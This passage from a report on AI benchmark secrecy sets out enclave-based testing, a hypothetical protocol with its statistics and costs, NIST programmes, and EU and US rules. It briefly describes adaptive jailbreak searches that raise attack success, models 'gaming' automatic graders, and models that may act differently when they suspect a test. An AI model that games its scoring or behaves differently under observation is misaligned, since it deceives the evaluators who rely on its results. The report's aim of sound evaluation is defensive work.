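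Testing organizations can partly answer this objection while keeping their test prompts secret. MLCommons publishes its standard for judging responses, its testing software and a sample of prompts. AISI has released parts of its evaluation software and a complete benchmark on whether AI systems admit to being AI. These releases let outsiders examine the method, but not check the secret evaluator's judgments. To check those, an independent auditor would have to read a random sample of official responses and report how many the evaluator had misjudged.

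### Repairing faults without the prompts

Developers also need examples of failures to fix them, and Google lacked these in the enclave test. AILuminate's practice set can supply them because it comes from the same pool as the official prompts and should expose the same kinds of failure. The practice set becomes less useful as models improve, since a chatbot that fails one prompt in a thousand will fail only about one practice prompt per category, which gives its developer little to learn from.

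AISI relies more on people who search for weaknesses, and it works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. A jailbreak is of little use as a test once the developer has fixed it, but the testers can look for another in the next model. They keep their skill in finding weaknesses, so they can tell the company about each discovery without giving away the next test.

This approach also reflects how determined attackers behave. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval used a program that kept adjusting its prompts to the target model, and their success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. A fixed set of prompts would have missed most of that weakness, even if the prompts had been kept secret.

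However, searches are harder to compare than scores on a fixed set. If testers take several hours to break one model and minutes to break another, the first may have better safeguards, or the testers may have had less luck with it. AISI's 40-fold improvement holds only if the testers were equally skilled and thorough in each search, which outsiders cannot verify.

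## A submission-only test for frontier models, worked through

The protocol in this section is hypothetical. It combines the arrangements described so far into one test of frontier models. The test uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics, programming and scientific calculation.

An evaluator commissions a bank of 2,400 questions and holds three rounds a year. Each round uses 400 new questions, so the bank lasts six rounds, or two years. From the second round on, models also answer 100 questions carried over from the previous round, which help the evaluator compare results between rounds. The evaluator picks these 100 at random before their first use and retires them after their second. It retires the other 300 after one round.

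### What 400 questions can measure

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score near 50 percent on 400 questions, that is 2.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent range extends about 5 points either way. Comparisons between two models are more precise because both answer the same questions. If they disagree on one question in five, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the test would detect a true gap of 6 points about four times in five. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using this kind of calculation to choose the number of questions.

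Harder questions take longer to write, so the same budget buys fewer of them. Suppose the evaluator can pay for 4,800 days of expert work:

| Work per question (assumed) | Questions in the bank | New questions per round | Standard error near 50% | Gap detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2,400 | 400 | 2.5 points | 6 points |
| 5 days | 960 | 160 | 4.0 points | 10 points |
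| 20 days | 240 | 40 | 7.9 points | about 18 points |

The last row might describe tasks that take a skilled person a day, since experts have to design each one, prepare its files and try it out. With 40 such tasks, the test can distinguish a strong model from a weak one but cannot rank the strongest models.

Running each task several times helps up to a point. With k runs per task, the standard error is

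√((B + W/k) / n),

where B is the variance in the model's chance of success from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance on half of the tasks and an 80 percent chance on the rest, so that B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. On 40 tasks, one run each gives a standard error of 7.9 points and five runs give 5.5. No number of runs brings it below 4.7, because 40 tasks remain a small sample of those the evaluator could have set. In its statistical report AI 800-3, NIST separates these sources of variation using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

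The questions may become too easy for models before the evaluator has used them all, judging by how quickly ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen. A model that scores 98 percent misses only eight of 400 questions, so a few faulty questions could decide the ranking. The evaluator should therefore write only the first year's 1,200 questions at the start and make the second year's harder if necessary.

Scores from different rounds then need a common reference. The evaluator can keep a model with public weights on its own machines and run it in every round. If its score falls, the new questions are probably harder, although the change between two rounds has a standard error of 3.5 points. Proprietary models, which the evaluator cannot keep, can be compared on the 100 questions carried over between rounds. If two models tested in successive rounds disagree on one in five of these questions, the difference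 between their scores on them has a standard error of 4.5 points.

### Who runs the test

NIST has started a similar program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it describes in a July road map (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on unreleased data, which outside organizations can supply. NIST plans to expand the program in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests and to leading commercial models.

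AITE began with three tasks that combine images and text: classifying measurements of quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), checking human genome data, and recognizing emergencies in video frames. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials for them, respectively. NIST's *AITE Test Results* initially listed only an example model, whose average error rate on the genome task was 0.56, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. These results show that NIST can run and score a model, but they don't show that frontier developers will submit theirs.

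In its *FAQs* for the program, NIST promises to protect submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. This handling rule does not physically prevent someone with access to the machines from copying the weights, so a frontier developer would probably want a technical barrier as well.

In the illustrative protocol, the model runs in a secure enclave on a cloud that neither the developer nor the evaluator owns. The evaluator rents the machines, and both parties verify the attestation themselves. This avoids the Gemini pilot's dependence on Google's cloud and attestation service, although a developer that owns a cloud may refuse to use another company's.

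The parties sign one agreement and review the basic software once for all six rounds, because staff time cost more than computing in the pilot. Trask and colleagues hope such checks will eventually become as automatic as those behind the padlock icon in a web browser.

### Models spread over many processors

Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 on eight H200 processors showed that an enclave on one machine can already hold a large model. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,128 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would fit, but with little room left for the text it was processing.

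A model with two trillion parameters would need at least two such machines. Each would have to prove what software it was running and encrypt everything it sent to the others. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone is confidential clusters of many machines, along with software that hides the model's architecture. No published evaluation appears to have run a proprietary frontier model this way, so nobody knows how much the encryption would slow it. The developer could instead compress the model to half a byte per parameter, but the evaluator would then test a different model from the one on sale.

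Computing costs are modest for short questions. Suppose each of 500 questions takes half an hour on an eight-processor machine, at $4 per processor-hour. The run uses 2,000 processor-hours and costs $8,000, and an enclave slowdown of 6.7 percent, like GLM-5.1's, adds about $540. The actual cost could be much lower, because one machine can usually work on many questions at once.

If a model is too large for any available enclave, the evaluator queries it remotely under a no-retention contract but assumes the developer keeps the questions anyway. The evaluator therefore waits until the last week of the round, after the enclave tests, and sends only the 300 questions it is about to retire. A leak then cannot directly affect later rounds, so the test does not have to wait for larger enclaves. Using only 300 questions raises the standard error to 2.9 points.

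### What the developer submits

The "system" consists of the weights, standing instructions, safety filters and any supporting software. The evaluator records all of them, along with the settings and the exact version of the test code. It leaves the safety filters on because customers use the model with them, and it reports refusals separately from wrong answers. A test of dangerous capabilities would need a run with the filters off.

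The supporting software can matter as much as the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The evaluator therefore runs each model once with a standard set of tools and once with the developer's own. It publishes both scores but ranks models by the standard one. It limits each question to half an hour of machine time. A limit on words or tokens would be harder to apply fairly, because models divide text differently.

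Developers also need questions for tuning their instructions and tools. The International Network warns that tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final result, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. In this test, developers can tune on retired questions, which leaves all 400 new ones for the final test. For the first round, the evaluator releases about 50 practice questions from outside the bank.

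### Entries, scores and retired questions

Each developer may enter one model per round, and a parent company and its subsidiaries count as one developer, which closes a gap in NIST's face recognition rules. If a developer could enter three equally good variants and publish the best, luck would add about 2 points to its score. A developer that releases models more often than every four months must leave some untested. The evaluator publishes every completed result, and no developer can withdraw after the run begins.

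The evaluator reports scores in whole percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Decimals would mean little with a standard error of 2.5 points, and developers could learn slightly more about the hidden questions from them. To limit what developers can learn, the evaluator also gives no results by topic or question until the questions are retired. Developers can't see their model's answers until then either, because a dishonest developer could submit code that hides parts of the questions in them.

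The evaluator publishes the retired questions and their answers a month after each round. Outsiders can then look for mistakes like those in FrontierMath, and the evaluator can correct everyone's scores. Publication also removes the advantage held by developers that received the questions through remote querying.

However, publishing the questions after each round gives developers more material to train on. Olmo 3 gained 10 to 11 points on unseen questions after training on a few reworded ones, which is four times this test's standard error. The evaluator can remove unused questions that closely resemble published ones, but it cannot stop developers from training on the general style of the questions. Keeping old questions secret would reduce such training, but mistakes would be harder to find, and developers whose models are queried remotely would keep their advantage. Publication seems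 better for harmless questions.

In the month before publication, the evaluator can check whether customers get the model it tested by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending the 300 retired questions to the public service. If two runs of the same model normally disagree on one question in ten, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap of more than about 4 points needs an explanation.

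The explanation may be innocent. The International Network notes that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on how a company serves it, for example if the company stores the weights less precisely or has a bug in its software. Serving customers from attested enclaves would allow a stronger check.

### Internet access, long tasks and human graders

Sealed tests suit questions that a model can answer using only what is on the machine. When NIST reviewed records of its agent tests, it found that models used the internet mostly to install software packages. On cybersecurity tasks, they also read documentation and looked up numbers in FactorDB, an online database of factorizations. NIST now runs its coding tests fully offline, but its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved websites.

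An approved list makes it harder for a model to find the answers, but it does not keep the questions secret, since a FactorDB lookup, for example, sends out a number from the problem. In the illustrative protocol, the evaluator instead puts copies of common packages, manuals and reference databases inside the enclave and blocks all outside connections. This would work for most programming tasks, but not for a task that depends on today's news or on using a real website, because a frozen copy tests a different skill.

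Isolation also doesn't prevent what NIST calls "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. The evaluator can add checks hidden from the model and review the records of its work. In its own reviews, NIST gave several AI models the intended solutions, had them look for cheating independently, and then had people check what they flagged. The AI reviewers could run inside the enclave.

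Long agent tasks cost more and give less precise scores. If each of 40 tasks occupies an eight-processor machine for 24 hours, the round costs about $31,000 at the assumed price, nearly four times as much as 500 short questions, yet the standard error is still 7.9 points. The evaluator could divide each task into stages and start the model at each stage from prepared files. That gives more results for the same design work, but it no longer tests whether a model can keep a project on course for a whole day. Long tasks should therefore have a separate score with its own error range.

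Human graders are slow, and every grader who reads the questions could leak them. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of 500 responses, grading one model takes 167 person-hours, and grading ten takes about one person's working year. The International Network recommends comparing an automatic grader with human judgments on a representative sample. People could grade 100 responses per model and leave the rest to a language model inside the enclave. But TREC's experience shows that developers may learn to tailor responses to such a judge, so the protocol uses questions with checkable answers wherever possible.

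The design is least suited to measuring how a model behaves when it does not suspect that it is being tested, because a sealed machine with no internet access may be a clue that it is.

### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues want benchmarks to keep their content private and make their design public. They count the scoring rules as content, along with the questions and answers. These rules include how the evaluator combines results into one score.

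Truong and colleagues' argument for private content draws on economic models in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to earn it. Suppose a developer can raise its mathematics score by 10 points, its programming score by 10, or each by 5. If it knows that mathematics counts for 80 percent of the total, it will work only on mathematics and gain 8 points. If the evaluator says only that one of the two subjects, chosen at random, will count for 80 percent, working on mathematics alone will gain either 8 points or 2. Splitting the effort guarantees 5 points, the same as the average from mathematics alone, so a developer that dislikes risk will improve both. They cite a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer showing that such uncertainty can work better than any fully open scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the evaluator about its own strengths.

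Hidden questions have a similar effect, because preparing for a few questions is risky when the evaluator may choose others. The illustrative protocol does not also hide the subject weights, because changing them between rounds could raise or lower a model's total without any change in its ability. The scoring rules are public too, since a program that compares an answer with a secret number reveals little.

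Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can backfire. In some of the theoretical models they review, developers who share information work out a hidden rule better than others, or the evaluator misjudges what developers believe about the test and gets less accurate results. The case for secrecy also depends on whether developers are gaming the test or improving their models. A developer that knows a test covers organic chemistry may make its model better at chemistry, which is a reason to publish the list of subjects.

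Supporters of full openness object that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favors those with special access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. For harmless questions, their approach resembles the illustrative protocol, since both need a steady supply of new questions and eventually make everything public. The only difference is that the protocol requires models to take the test before publication, so outsiders find mistakes after the first scores have appeared. The two approaches conflict over questions about weapons or cyberattacks, which the evaluator could never publish. An independent auditor would have to read a random sample of those questions.

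US government testing currently falls short of the public half of the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. Evaluators have good reasons to hide hacking tasks, but those reasons do not justify withholding a description of what the tests measure and how they are scored.

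### What current rules ask for

The main European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk".

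According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Contamination threatens internal validity because a score that depends on leaked answers is wrong even as a measure of performance on the test. A developer could meet this requirement by keeping its questions secret or by showing in some other way that leaks did not affect the result.

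According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark results, so contamination or tuning could make a model look as safe as an earlier one and help the company avoid outside testing. Hidden test questions would make that comparison more reliable.

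The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026, by demanding information or model access, or by ordering a recall. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies therefore need outside evaluations when they release a model, so the illustrative protocol accepts enclave entries throughout each four-month round.

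American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to the International Network's guidance, which was published in July and builds on the draft, evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping questions, answers or both private. The guidance does not require this, and it leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first.

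The network's document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 22, 2027, begins to address these studies. An evaluator cannot run them entirely inside an enclave, because the human participants have to see the tasks.
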